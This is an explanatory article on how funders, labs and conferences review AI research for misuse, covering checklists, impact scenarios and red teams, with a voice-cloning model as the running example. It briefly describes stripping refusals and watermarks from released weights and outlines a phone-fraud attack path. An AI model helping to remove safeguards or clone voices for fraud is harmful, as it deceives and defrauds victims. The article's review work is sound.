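# Checklists, impact scenarios and red teaming as ways to review AI research for misuse

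## What it means to review AI research for misuse

Reviewing research for misuse means looking for ways that people other than the researchers could use the results to do harm. Funders, universities, companies and journals all do some version of this. Biologists, whose knowledge can be used to make weapons as well as to treat disease, have done it for longer than computer scientists. Both fields commonly use three tools: checklists that researchers fill in about their own work, scenarios that trace how a result could lead to harm, and red teams, whose members play the attacker.

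Suppose a university lab has trained a model that copies a voice from ten seconds of speech. The lab built it for people who have lost their voices to illness or surgery, some of whom have no recording of themselves longer than a voicemail greeting. It plans to publish a paper, the code and the model's weights, which are the learned numbers needed to run it. But a stranger can also get about ten seconds of someone's speech from a video on social media, and fraudsters already use copied voices. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes impostors who pose as a loved one to get money from ordinary people, and executives who authorised transfers of millions. It also cites a study in which listeners mistook AI copies for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

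### Dual use, misuse potential and research of concern

In European export law, dual-use goods are those with both civilian and military applications. Research policy needs a wider definition, because misuse also includes civilian crimes such as telephone fraud. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines dual use research as legitimate research whose results people can use for "benevolent or harmful purposes". *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use for researchers in language technology as the malicious reuse of artefacts that their makers developed without harmful intent. Artefacts are the things a project releases besides the paper, such as code, data and models. This definition applies the term to the act of reuse, whereas most policies apply it to the research that makes the act possible. The second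 usage is more practical for a reviewer, who has to assess the research before any misuse has happened.

On either reading, the term "dual use" does little to distinguish one project from another. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, a report for Germany's main research funder and its national academy, find risks of misuse in almost every discipline, even linguistics, where work on speech recognition may help a state listen in on its citizens. A reviewer needs to judge the degree of misuse potential, which is how far a piece of research would help someone who wants to cause harm, beyond what that person could do without it. For the voice-copying project, the comparison is with the voice tools already online, many of which are free or cheap and require no expertise. If the lab's model needs ten seconds of voicemail,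 it adds something when those tools need a minute of clean speech, but little when they already work with ten seconds.

Bengio and colleagues call this quantity marginal risk and point out its weakness, which is that small increases can add up over time. Many labs may each be right that their own contribution is slight, while the fraudster's tools get steadily better.

US policy long used the category "dual use research of concern" (DURC) to decide which research needed oversight. The US government's 2024 definition covers life-science research that one can reasonably anticipate will yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misapply, "with no, or only minor, modification", to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. "Reasonably anticipated" means that people with the relevant expertise would expect the outcome with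 a non-trivial likelihood. They need not be confident of it, but a technically possible outcome that is highly unlikely does not count. The 2012 wording, which survives in the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, was slightly narrower and covered only results that someone could misapply "directly".

To fall into the broader of the policy's two categories, a project had to involve a listed pathogen or toxin and be likely to produce one of nine listed outcomes, such as easier transmission. It then also had to meet the definition of DURC. Voluntary guidance covered computational work.

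In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced all this, and the official definitions no longer include the term DURC. The new policy centres on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. It prohibits purely computational research only when a foreign institution, person or country that the government has listed as a concern takes part. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance for the policy. DURC still matters because most research on how well reviewers judge misuse used the concept.

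Neither US policy would cover a voice model. The German definition would, since it spans all fields and counts harm to property as well as to life and health. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert describe security-relevant research as "of concern" when misuse can occur directly and the potential damage is significant. Misuse of the voice model would be direct, since it requires only a download and a clip. Sensible reviewers could disagree about whether the damage would be significant.

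### Misuse, accidents, bias and faults

Research can cause harm without anyone intending it. Biologists distinguish biosafety, which guards against accidents such as an infected lab worker, from biosecurity, which guards against theft and deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues similarly divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from wide deployment, though they note that one risk can fall into several of these categories. Kaffee and colleagues exclude bias from their definition of dual use. For example, a translation system that treats men and women differently causes harm, but no one has adapted it for a new and malicious purpose.

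The voice-copying project could go wrong in all of these ways. A student could upload patients' recordings by mistake, which would be an accident. The model might copy speakers of some dialects badly, which would be bias, or garble a drug's name while a patient talks to a pharmacist, which would be a product fault. The lab can find the bias and the fault by testing the model with the people it was built for. Such testing will not reveal misuse, because the fraudster who copies a grandson's voice needs the model to work as the lab intended.

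### What AI research releases, and why release is hard to undo

The parts of an AI project help an attacker to different degrees. A skilled group could rebuild the model from the paper, given time, speech data and computing power. The code saves that group most of the programming, and the data lets it train its own model. The weights save nearly all of the work, because anyone who downloads them can run the finished model within hours. A reviewer can therefore reach different verdicts on the paper and the weights.

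Weights are also the part that a lab is least able to take back. Bengio and colleagues explain that a hosting site can remove a model, which hinders casual misusers, but anyone who has already copied it can keep it or post it elsewhere. Developers also cannot make people install a corrected version. A user who holds the weights can remove safeguards by retraining the model to drop its refusals or by deleting the code that blocks harmful requests. If the voice lab added an inaudible watermark to mark every output as synthetic, skilled users could strip it out.

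A lab that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can still let people use the model through a website, let other programs send it requests, or even let outsiders adjust it, and it can cut off access when it sees abuse. The drawback is that legitimate users lose the benefits of open weights, which let other researchers look for flaws and let patients run the model at home without sending recordings of their voices to anyone. Still, a lab can release the weights later but can't take them back once they are out, so reviewers have much less left to decide after a release.

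### When review happens and who does it

Several recent works stress that responsibility for reviewing research for misuse is shared. One of them, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), cites a World Health Organization framework that spreads responsibility for biological risks across scientists, institutions, funders, publishers, governments and private organisations, throughout the life of a project. The obvious drawback is that each party can assume another has done the review.

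The earliest review takes place when researchers apply for funding, and the first reviewer is usually the applicant. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert report that the European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, requires an ethical self-assessment that covers misuse. In some of its calls for proposals, Germany's research ministry similarly requires applicants to check for a risk of significant misuse and, if they find one, to weigh it against the benefits and say how they will reduce it. The US government's 2026 policy has more stages. The lead researcher first attests in writing whether the proposal could amount to dangerous gain-of-function research. If it could, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse the risks and benefits. An independent federal body then makes a recommendation to the funder, within 90 days if practicable.

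Researchers can easily act on a review at this stage because they haven't started the work, but reviewers have only a plan to judge. The voice lab may have promised its funder a model that needs five minutes of speech, then discovered two years later that ten seconds was enough.

A mid-project review is meant to catch such surprises. Under the same US policy, a researcher whose work may have crossed into the prohibited category must stop at once and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. The institution's committee also re-examines approved projects at least once a year. An AI lab could set a similar trigger, such as reviewing the project again whenever the amount of speech the system needs falls by half.

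Reviewers have something concrete to examine once the model exists and the paper is in draft. Kaffee and colleagues argue that harms are often easier to identify at this point than when researchers choose their topic. The reviewers may be colleagues, a company's release team or a university committee. In Germany, the committees for ethics in security-relevant research advise, but the researcher remains responsible. Before releasing *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a paper on self-spreading malicious software, the researchers consulted several university offices and left some operational details out of the text.

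Journal editors and conference reviewers come last. They can ask for changes, demand an ethics statement or reject the paper, and the US policy suggests that editors consider stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous gain-of-function work. They have less power in AI than they appear to, because AI researchers commonly post papers online before a journal or conference accepts them. The paper on worms, for example, was public while it was still under peer review.

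### What reviewers can decide

The choice is rarely between publishing and not publishing. For the voice-copying project, the main options look like this:

| Decision | What the lab would do |
|---|---|
| Publish in full | Put paper, code and weights online together |
| Redact | Publish the paper without the training step that cut the sample to ten seconds |
| Restrict access | Give the weights to speech clinics that apply, or run the model on a website with registered users |
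| Stage the release | Publish the paper now, give the weights to a few clinics, and decide on wider release after a year without abuse |
| Modify | Add a watermark, or train the model to refuse the voices of public figures |
| Stop | Shelve the model |

Researchers often publish part of their work and withhold or restrict the rest. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how public posts become citations in AI search engines, reports quantitative results but leaves out the templates that would help a manipulator write such posts. The team argues that the marginal risk is low because firms already sell this kind of manipulation, so the results help defenders more than attackers. The argument is reasonable, though the team also wanted to publish. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) is a set of 107 tests of how AI agents handle risky biology tasks. Two paired examples are public,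 and access to the full set is restricted.

Biologists have more options. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) offered reviewers eight measures adapted from US guidance, ranging from extra training and closer monitoring to changing or ending the experiment. But Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert point out that leaving research undone can itself be an ethical problem, for example when it blocks a therapy. Shelving a voice model would harm people who cannot speak and could have used it.

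### Three tools for finding misuse potential

A self-assessment checklist is a fixed list of questions that researchers answer about their own project, such as who could misuse it and what the researchers have done to prevent that. It takes little effort and every project can use one, but the answers come from people who want to publish.

An impact scenario describes, in words or numbers, how a research result could lead to harm step by step. For the voice model, the steps might be that someone downloads it, chooses a victim, phones them and takes their money, with an estimate at each step of how much the model helps.

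A red team is a group of people who act as attackers to find out what harm a piece of research or a system makes possible. The voice lab could give colleagues the model's weights and ask them to spend a week trying to fool a volunteer's family. Red teams cost far more than checklists and impact scenarios, but they supply evidence rather than judgement.

### What it would mean to catch misuse potential

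A review catches misuse potential when it flags a project whose release would help someone do harm, early enough to change what happens. Terms from medical testing can describe how often it succeeds. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which 20 are truly concerning. The base rate, the share of all projects that are concerning, is 2%. If reviewers flag 15 of the 20, their sensitivity, the share of concerning projects that they flag, is 75%. If they leave 882 of the 980 harmless papers unflagged, their specificity, the share of harmless projects that they leave unflagged, is 90%. Reviewers can raise sensitivity by flagging more papers, but they will then flag more harmless ones too, which lowers specificity.

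Agreement between reviewers is a different property, and it is easier to measure because it requires no knowledge of the correct answers, but reviewers who agree perfectly may all be wrong. The percentage of papers they agree on can also overstate their consistency when they flag few papers. Suppose that two reviewers each flag 50 of the 1,000 papers and have only 25 in common. They agree on 95% of all papers, but on only a third of the 75 that either flagged. If each had flagged 50 at random, they would still have agreed on about 90%. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the remainder by the largest value it could have taken. Here it is about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

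Calculating sensitivity requires knowing which 20 papers were concerning, and such a list seldom exists for research. If the voice lab publishes everything and no fraud comes to light, the model may have been harmless, or criminals may have used it without anyone tracing the calls. Bengio and colleagues note that victims of AI fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment, and that synthetic content is hard to trace to its maker. If a committee stops the release, no one will see what it would have done. Even if investigators proved that a criminal used the lab's model for fraud, they still might not know whether the criminal could have done as well with another tool.

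The share of research that raises concern is just as uncertain. Greene and colleagues gave experienced reviewers the US definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) and asked what share of current synthetic biology research had the potential to meet it. The reviewers' answers ranged from 3% to 100%. Part of that spread probably comes from the vague phrase "has the potential", but with this much disagreement among experts, the field has no agreed set of right answers.

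Missed risks are the hardest errors to count because few people look again at a project that its authors have declared harmless. The new US policy partly addresses this by allowing the federal review body to audit up to a quarter of such declarations each year, but an audit may miss the same risks as the original assessment.

Researchers who study review therefore use substitutes for the truth, comparing reviewers with a panel of experts or with one another, or running an experiment on the harm itself. For the voice model, such an experiment could ask one group of volunteers to deceive listeners with the lab's weights and another to try it with the tools already online. The difference in their success is the uplift, which is how much better a person can do a harmful task than with only what was available before. The lab would learn how much its model helps a fraudster, but not how many fraudsters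 would download it.

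## How self-assessment checklists work

Few labs will run an uplift experiment for every project, so institutions mostly start with a checklist to decide which projects deserve a closer look. Biologists have the most detailed checklists. AI conferences have them too, though most cover misuse alongside topics such as statistics and data licences.

### The Dual-Use Quickscan

The Dual-Use Quickscan is a free web tool from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office, the national information centre for organisations that handle high-risk biological material. It is meant for people who work with microorganisms, their products or knowledge about them. In *Dual-Use Quickscan* (2021), Vennis, Schaap and colleagues describe how they built it. They extracted questions from 22 sources, ranging from US and Canadian government guidance to a report by a student team, and grouped them by theme. Biorisk experts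 judged which themes mattered and wrote yes/no questions for them, each with an explanation and examples from published research. A committee of researchers, safety officers and other specialists then commented on whether any themes were missing or superfluous and whether the wording was clear.

This process makes it likely that the questions cover what specialists worry about. An ordinary researcher who answers them may still fail to recognise a dangerous project, and Vennis and colleagues report no test of the questions on projects whose misuse potential was already known.

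The 15 questions fall into three groups: the biological agent, knowledge and technology, and the consequences of misuse. The first 11 mainly concern the agent. The researcher states whether it counts as a high-risk pathogen, and whether the work is likely to change which hosts or tissues it infects, or make it more virulent, better able to survive outside a host, easier to spread, more easily absorbed into the body, or more resistant to drugs and other treatments. The researcher also considers whether the agent could weaken immunity in people, animals or plants, whether the work helps to reconstruct an extinct or eradicated agent, and whether it could affect detection or diagnosis, or make the agent more harmful, including as a weapon.

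Question 12, which is much broader, is whether others are likely to be able to use the project's knowledge and technologies for malicious purposes. The last three questions are whether misuse could have harmful consequences for ecology, the economy or society. The examples include two organisms that a list of dangerous pathogens would miss: yeast that turns sugar into opiates, which might lead to homemade heroin, and bacteria that break down metals, which someone could use to destroy electronics.

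For each question the researcher can answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". There are three ways to read the result:

- One or more "yes" answers suggest dual-use characteristics, and the more there are, the likelier this is.
- One or more "unknown" answers mean that the picture is unclear for now and may change as the work goes on.
- If every answer is "no", dual-use potential is unlikely, but the researcher can't rule it out.

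The count of "yes" answers is unweighted, so rebuilding an extinct virus adds as much to it as possible economic damage. The missing weights matter less because a single "yes" or "unknown" is enough reason to talk to a biorisk management adviser, typically the institution's biological safety officer. This low threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. If researchers with harmless projects wrongly answered "yes" to each of the 15 questions 5% of the time, independently of their other answers, 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, of harmless projects would go to the adviser. In practice, answers to related questions would tend to go together, which would lower the figure. A high rate of false alarms is tolerable if each one leads only to a short conversation.

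After that conversation, the adviser and the researcher can carry out a risk assessment and write a plan to reduce the risks. They review the project again once the measures are in place. If doubts remain, they can take the case to an institutional committee, which may include managers, virologists and ethicists. Vennis and colleagues recommend using the Quickscan when researchers apply for a grant, when a project changes in important ways, when it produces unforeseen results, and before publication. A voice lab that followed this advice would have completed the Quickscan again when it discovered that ten seconds of speech was enough.

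The Quickscan keeps answers only on the user's own computer, and the user can save the result as a PDF. For security reasons, the Biosecurity Office receives nothing, so it cannot count how many projects produced a "yes". Nobody can check whether projects without a "yes" later caused problems either, so the tool's sensitivity and specificity are unknown. A university could study this itself if its adviser kept the PDFs and compared them with later committee decisions.

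### Tools for institutions and committees

The same office had earlier built a tool for rating whole organisations, which Sijnesael, van den Berg and colleagues (2014) describe in *Novel Dutch Self-Assessment Biosecurity Toolkit to Identify Biorisk Gaps*. Users answer up to ten yes/no questions on each of eight "pillars", such as personnel reliability, transport security and awareness. A "no" means that a safeguard is missing, and users who are unsure should answer "no". Each pillar gets a percentage score, and the lowest becomes the organisation's overall score. This rule makes sense for security, because a thief needs only one weak point. A laboratory that scores 90% on seven pillars and 30% on the eighth therefore gets 30% overall, although its average is 82.5%.

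However, a high score reveals little about any particular project. In one of the paper's invented examples, a vaccine company has strict entrance controls and checks its employees' backgrounds, but has no procedure for research that turns out to be dual use. Those measures would not stop a harmful method from being published in a journal.

Meulenbelt, van Passel and colleagues (2019) report in *The Vulnerability Scan, a Web Tool to Increase Institutional Biosecurity Resilience* that users of the toolkit needed more nuance. Their scan kept the toolkit's eight pillars but replaced the yes/no questions with multiple-choice ones and added short scenarios for staff to discuss. In one scenario, an experiment makes an otherwise harmless strain much more virulent. Forty experts tested the scan before its launch in 2017. The later Quickscan returned to yes/no answers, with "unknown" as a third option,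 because its designers wanted something short that researchers would use.

In Germany, the committees for ethics in security-relevant research advise on work from all disciplines, so a list of pathogens would be little help to most of the people who consult them. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert present three sets of guiding questions instead. The first helps determine whether a project needs the committee's advice, the second is for handling the enquiry, and the third is for the final assessment and advice. The German questions therefore also cover the stage that the Quickscan leaves to a conversation with the adviser. They also give committee members a common starting point when the subject is unfamiliar, as a voice model might be to a committee of biologists and lawyers.

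### What AI conferences require

NeurIPS (2021), a leading machine-learning conference, drew up its paper checklist with input from dozens of researchers. The organisers borrowed from existing lists on reproducibility, from templates for documenting data and models, and from guidance on reporting negative impacts. Most of the 16 items in the 2026 version still concern the quality of the research, such as whether the paper reports error bars. Three bear on misuse:

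- Item 9 is whether the research conforms in every respect with the conference's code of ethics.
- Item 10 is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts.
- Item 11 is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models "that have a high risk for misuse".

Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A", which can mean not applicable or not available, and add a sentence or two of justification. NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review, but "no" and "N/A" are generally not grounds for rejection. A "yes" to item 10 means the authors have written something about harm, whether a careful analysis or one vague sentence. The most important answer for misuse review is "N/A" to item 11, by which authors declare that their paper poses no misuse risk. They make this judgement themselves and then need not describe any safeguards.

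The guidelines also ask authors to point out only those harmful applications to which their work has a direct path. An author who improves the quality of generative models could reasonably mention deepfakes, for example, but one who develops a generic method for training neural networks need not mention that it would help people train deepfake models faster.

The code of ethics behind item 9 is more specific. NeurIPS expects researchers to say whether their approach could facilitate deception that leads to theft, fraud or harassment, and whether someone could use it to impersonate public figures. These questions fit the voice-copying project almost exactly. A lab that reads only the checklist might stop at disinformation and fake profiles, which are among the examples under item 10. Reading the code before answering would make telephone fraud hard to overlook.

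Reviewers, the chairs who oversee them and ethics reviewers can all see the answers, and the conference publishes the final answers with the paper. An answer leads to further scrutiny only if a reviewer or chair flags the paper for a possible violation of the code. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper but can't reject it themselves, although the programme chairs can in extreme cases.

Item 4 of the checklist makes some precautions harder to take. Authors must state whether they have disclosed everything needed to reproduce their main results, and reviewers of experimental papers will view a "no" unfavorably. NeurIPS lets authors restrict access to a model, for instance to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to check the results. But if the main contribution is a new algorithm, the paper should make clear how to reproduce it. The voice lab could therefore keep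 its weights on its own computers fairly easily, but would find it harder to justify leaving out the training step that cut the sample to ten seconds.

Language technology conferences have a similar system. In ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, question A2 is whether authors discussed any potential risks of their work. Under the guidance, authors should consider dual use, meaning benefits and harms from a system that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results (which could include a misdiagnosis), and from misuse (which could include a scam). Authors who answer "yes" give the section of the paper with the discussion, and those who answer "no" explain why. A justified "no" is acceptable, but ACL Rolling Review rejects submissions without review if they systematically lack the required sections or explanations. This penalty gives authors more reason to fill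 in the form than to think hard about it.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) goes furthest in limiting what authors must foresee. Its 2026 rules, *Research Ethics*, adapt the NeurIPS code. Authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with their methods, data or applications, and to explain their decisions. They need not comprehensively address risks from unforeseeable or speculative uses of general-purpose methods, which may fall outside the scope of the research. Reviewers can flag a paper under six headings, including discrimination, privacy and security, and legal compliance. None is called misuse, and the closest is "inappropriate potential applications", with weapons as an example.

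The exemption is sensible up to a point, because if every author had to speculate about misuse, reviewers would read thousands of nearly identical paragraphs. But authors decide what counts as speculative, and they benefit from defining it broadly. The voice model would not qualify for the exemption, because it is designed to copy strangers' voices. However, the lab could present the same training step as a general method for learning from short samples, with speech as one of several test cases, and then argue that telephone fraud was outside the paper's scope.

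### The NLP checklist and the voice-copying project

Kaffee and colleagues wrote eight questions that deal only with dual use, for conferences on natural language processing (NLP) to add to their existing lists. Researchers can answer them when they choose a topic and again before publication. The first five concern the artefacts and what others could do with them, and the last three concern prevention. The voice lab might answer them like this:

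| Question | A candid answer from the lab |
|---|---|
| Did you outline the intended use? | Yes, speech for people who have lost their voices |
| Can companies or governments use the artefacts for surveillance? | Perhaps, since the part of the model that captures a voice might also help to recognise speakers |
| Can anyone use them for military purposes? | Yes, for example to fake an order in an officer's voice |
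| Can anyone use them to harm or oppress groups, particularly marginalised ones? | Yes, for example to discredit an activist with a fake recording |
| Can anyone use them to manipulate people, for example with disinformation? | Yes, for example with a fake recording of a candidate |
| Did you use institutional or other resources to limit misuse? | No |
| Did your institution give you ethics training that covered misuse? | No, only training on patients' consent |
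| Did your institution's ethics board review the artefacts for dual use and approve them? | No, it approved only the recording of patients |

These answers should make the lab hesitate before it uploads the weights, because they show several plausible kinds of misuse that nobody outside the project has considered. A lab with a letter from its ethics board may believe that the matter is settled, a common misunderstanding that the last answer corrects. ACL Rolling Review similarly warns authors that ethics board approval does not excuse them from discussing societal impact.

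Telephone fraud is missing from the table, although it is the misuse that the lab has most reason to expect. Kaffee and colleagues based the questions on harms that people in the field had named in a survey. Crime was among them, but they left it out because they considered it too broad and thought that the other questions could cover it. The fifth question could cover a fraudster who copies a grandson's voice, since he manipulates the victim. But its examples are disinformation and polarisation, which may lead researchers to think of politics. The question would therefore give little help to a lab that did not already have fraud in mind.

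The checklist also leaves out how much the model would add to what a criminal already has. Its questions are about whether anyone *can* use the artefacts for harm, so a lab whose model worked worse than free tools would give the same answers as the lab in the example. The answers do not help the lab choose between publishing in full, restricting access and the other options, because the questions treat code, data and weights together. The lab needs an impact scenario or a test to make these decisions.

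### Lists and open questions

Questions are easiest to answer consistently when they refer to a list. Two biologists will usually agree on whether a pathogen is on an official list, and an auditor can check their answer, but they may well disagree about whether knowledge from a project is likely to help someone with malicious aims. However, a list covers only what its writers thought of. Vennis and colleagues note that an influential 2004 US report named seven types of experiment and fifteen pathogens, and that others could also raise concern. They therefore built most of the Quickscan around properties, such as virulence and drug resistance, that apply to new organisms as well as familiar ones.

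Even questions about properties can miss AI models for biology. *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics* (2026) criticises the older US policy on dual-use research of concern for its static lists of agents and experiments, which miss protein language models. These models learn patterns in the sequences of known proteins and can help to design new ones. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) notes that a model that designs antibodies to bind to an influenza protein could also help someone improve the fit between a virus and the cells it infects. A researcher who trains such a model may have no biological agent in the laboratory, and so could truthfully answer "no" to most of the Quickscan's questions about biological agents. The general question about knowledge and technology would be the most likely to produce a "yes".

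One response is to focus less on the wording of questions and more on the process around them. Hattab (2026), in *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence*, adapts a three-phase assessment for institutions to biological research that uses AI. The phases are identifying possible concerns, weighing risks against benefits, and repeatedly reviewing and deciding. The paper turns these into ten tips for researchers, groups and institutions that work with biological sequences. Hattab argues that such AI lowers barriers to misuse, but notes that experts still dispute by how much. Repeated review makes sense if the size of the risk is uncertain and the tools keep changing, because answers given only at the start of a project will soon be out of date.

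The tools also differ in what happens to the answers:

| Tool | Grounds for concern | Scoring | Who reads the answers | What a worrying answer leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Use Quickscan | Properties of the agent, its knowledge and technology, and consequences of misuse | One "yes" or "unknown" is enough for a discussion | The researcher and the biorisk adviser | A discussion, then a risk assessment if needed |
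| Dutch toolkit of 2014 | Missing security measures | The lowest of eight percentages | The organisation | Suggestions for improvement |
| NLP dual-use checklist | Four named kinds of harm, and missing precautions | None | The researchers, and others if the paper includes it | No set consequence |
| NeurIPS checklist | Societal impacts, high-risk releases and breaches of the ethics code | None | Reviewers, chairs, ethics reviewers and later the public | Ethics comments, if a reviewer or chair flags the paper |

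Public answers let outsiders challenge a careless "N/A". They also discourage candour, because a detailed account of how to misuse a model could help someone do it, and authors may fear that a candid answer will count against them. The Dutch designers chose to keep answers private because, as Meulenbelt and colleagues argue, users must feel comfortable enough to answer honestly. For a single institution, the best compromise seems to be a confidential form that goes to a trained adviser, if the adviser keeps records.

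### The case for and against checklists

The strongest argument for checklists is that researchers can use them early, whereas Vennis and colleagues observe that authorities often consider dual-use concerns only when a paper is close to publication. A checklist at the grant stage might lead the voice lab to plan for restricted access, or to ask patients whether they would accept a model that runs on a website. Checklists also prompt researchers who have never thought about misuse to consider it, and give junior team members an accepted reason to raise it.

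Experience in medicine offers some support for checklists. Kaffee and colleagues cite work finding that simple checklists are most effective at reducing human error, and that complex fields need them to make sure people take the minimum necessary steps. But a surgical team can check at once whether it has the right patient, while a researcher considering misuse has to predict what strangers will do and may never learn whether the prediction was right. Checklists should therefore work better for the precautions a lab has taken, such as a review by the ethics board, than for the harms it expects.

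The main objection to checklists is that people learn to fill them in without thinking. Researchers can copy last year's paragraph on societal impact and truthfully answer "yes". Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge a related criticism, that checklists can shift responsibility away from the people who create the software, and describe their own list as only a starting point for discussion. Longer lists would cover more kinds of misuse, but would take more time and make careless answers more likely.

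A knowledgeable reader can correct some weak answers. A biorisk adviser who receives 15 quick "no" answers can call the researcher and ask how the experiment works. A large conference has no such adviser for each of its thousands of papers, so a weak answer about misuse will go unchallenged unless a reviewer, who is also checking the proofs and statistics, notices it.

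## How impact scenarios are built and quantified

A lab learns from a worrying checklist answer that someone could misuse its work. To choose between full and restricted release, it also needs to know who would misuse the work, by what steps, and how much damage the release would add. Impact scenarios are built in two ways. Social scientists ask members of the public or professionals to write short stories about a technology's effects, then sort the harms in the stories by type. Risk analysts pick one harm and trace each step an attacker would have to take, often with a probability at each step. Story writing is better at finding harms that nobody had listed, while tracing an attacker's steps lets a lab compare releasing the work with withholding it.

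### Stories about future harm

For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) recruited 156 residents of the European Union through an online survey platform. A third were news consumers, a third worked in content creation (as journalists or copywriters, for instance), and a third worked in information technology. Each wrote a fictional story of about 300 words about how generative AI could harm the news environment in their own society five years ahead. The story needed a setting, characters with motives, and a plot that led to some impact. Its main character had to come from the writer's own group, because participants in an earlier trial had struggled to imagine people they knew little about. After writing their stories, participants explained what could reduce the risk and who should be responsible for doing it. They earned £11, and the best tenth earned £2 more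 for stories that were creative, specific, believable and plausible.

The researchers discarded 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that looked machine-written, which left 119. They judged a story machine-written if it had at least two of four warning signs, such as a writing time under 20 minutes or a high score from detection software. Two of the researchers then independently labelled the harms in 30 stories and merged their categories, and one of them labelled the rest. The final list has 50 types of impact under ten themes, including labour, security and trust in the media.

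Some harms came up in only one group's stories. Only news consumers wrote about mental harm, for example, and only technology developers wrote about loss of control. One news consumer imagined a criminal gang with ties to former journalists and presenters hacking a radio station, a scenario that a security specialist might not have thought of. Most of the harms on the list, such as job losses, clickbait and factual errors, don't require an attacker. A reviewer concerned with misuse can still separate these out, because Kieslich and colleagues also noted whether the people in a story acted out of malice, negligence or good intentions.

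The number of stories about a harm does not show how probable it is. Participants were told to describe a negative impact and offered a bonus for creativity, so they had no reason to write that nothing much would happen. They were also mostly white and well educated. For the voice-copying project, the lab could ask patients, grandparents and bank staff who deal with fraud to write such stories. At least one would probably describe a phone call from a fake grandson, which is not on the dual-use checklist for language technology.

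Asking outsiders is useful partly because developers tend to be optimistic about their own systems. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) cites research that found this optimism even where the system performed rather poorly. For the study, 106 people in the United States wrote about personal chatbots and could choose between desirable and undesirable effects. They also explained why the effects mattered to them, which gives a reviewer some idea of which harms people would accept in exchange for a benefit.

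Recruiting a hundred writers for every project would be expensive, so *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) used the language model GPT-4 to write the stories. Given only a broad theme, it wrote stories that clustered around a few harms. Nine of ten stories about well-being involved mental harm and none involved physical harm, although the human writers had described both. The researchers therefore prompted the model with each of the 50 impact types from the earlier study. Newer models may cover a wider range, but in this experiment GPT-4 relied on a list that people had already made, so it was of little use for finding harms missing from that list.

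For each type of impact, GPT-4 wrote three stories set in 2029, then rewrote each one as if the European Union's transparency rules for AI applied. The researchers dropped 33 of the 150 pairs after checking whether they fitted their impact type. Then 234 people rated the remaining stories for severity, plausibility, magnitude and how far the harm fell on vulnerable groups. The raters thought the rules would help with labour and well-being but do little about security or social cohesion. These ratings measure people's reactions to stories and rewrites by the same model, and the rules' real effects could differ.

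In a follow-up, *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) ranked harms by combining four such ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave severity a weight of 0.4 and the other three ratings 0.2 each. An expert on the team then replaced three of the top ten harms with others that seemed easier to address through policy. Members of the public proposed remedies, which the team condensed into 228 pairs of an actor and an action.

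A weighted average is a reasonable way to choose topics for discussion, but it can mislead a reviewer who has to judge risk. Suppose raters gave telephone fraud with a copied voice 4 for severity, 5 for plausibility, 3 for magnitude and 4 for vulnerable groups, for a weighted score of 4.0. A far-fetched catastrophe with 1 for plausibility and 5 for everything else would score 4.2 and rank higher. If analysts instead multiply the damage by its probability, an almost impossible harm gets a low total unless the damage would be enormous.

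### Tracing a path from attacker to victim

To trace a misuse path, an analyst names an actor, their aim and their resources, then lists each step leading to the harm and what might block that step. In the voice example, the actor could be a small gang with laptops and no training in machine learning who want a quick payment from an elderly person. The gang has to download the model, find a recording of the victim's relative, copy the voice, call the victim, persuade them and collect the money. The plan might fail because the relative has posted no videos, the victim calls the real relative back, or the bank delays the transfer.

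Biosecurity specialists use a similar sequence, which *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls the "biorisk chain". It starts with a malicious or misguided intention and moves to an idea, then to biological data such as a genome, and finally to a live agent that someone has to grow and test. An AI model that designs sequences could help with the data, but the attacker would still need laboratory skills and materials for the later stages. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends mapping the process for each scenario before choosing policies, because it is possible to intervene at every stage.

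The answer also depends on who the attacker is. In *AI and Biorisk*, CSET advises assessing each combination of user and AI tool separately. A state agency trying to fake an officer's order might already have a better voice model than the lab's, so the release would add little to its abilities, even though one success could do far more damage than a telephone fraud.

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, organise the evidence for such paths in three stages. They call the AI system X and the malicious use Y, and first identify candidates for Y by asking experts, looking at past incidents or reading existing lists of risks. The stages are:

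- **Plausibility:** can X do Y at all, even once? Experts try it out, usually as red teams. Success at a similar but harmless task may be enough, and a near miss may count too if further training or extra tools could close the gap.
- **Performance:** how well does X do Y? Researchers measure quality, reliability and cost, and compare X with other methods, including a person working without it.
- **Observed use:** do people use X for Y in practice? Companies monitor their own services, journalists and other investigators look for cases, and researchers analyse databases of incidents.

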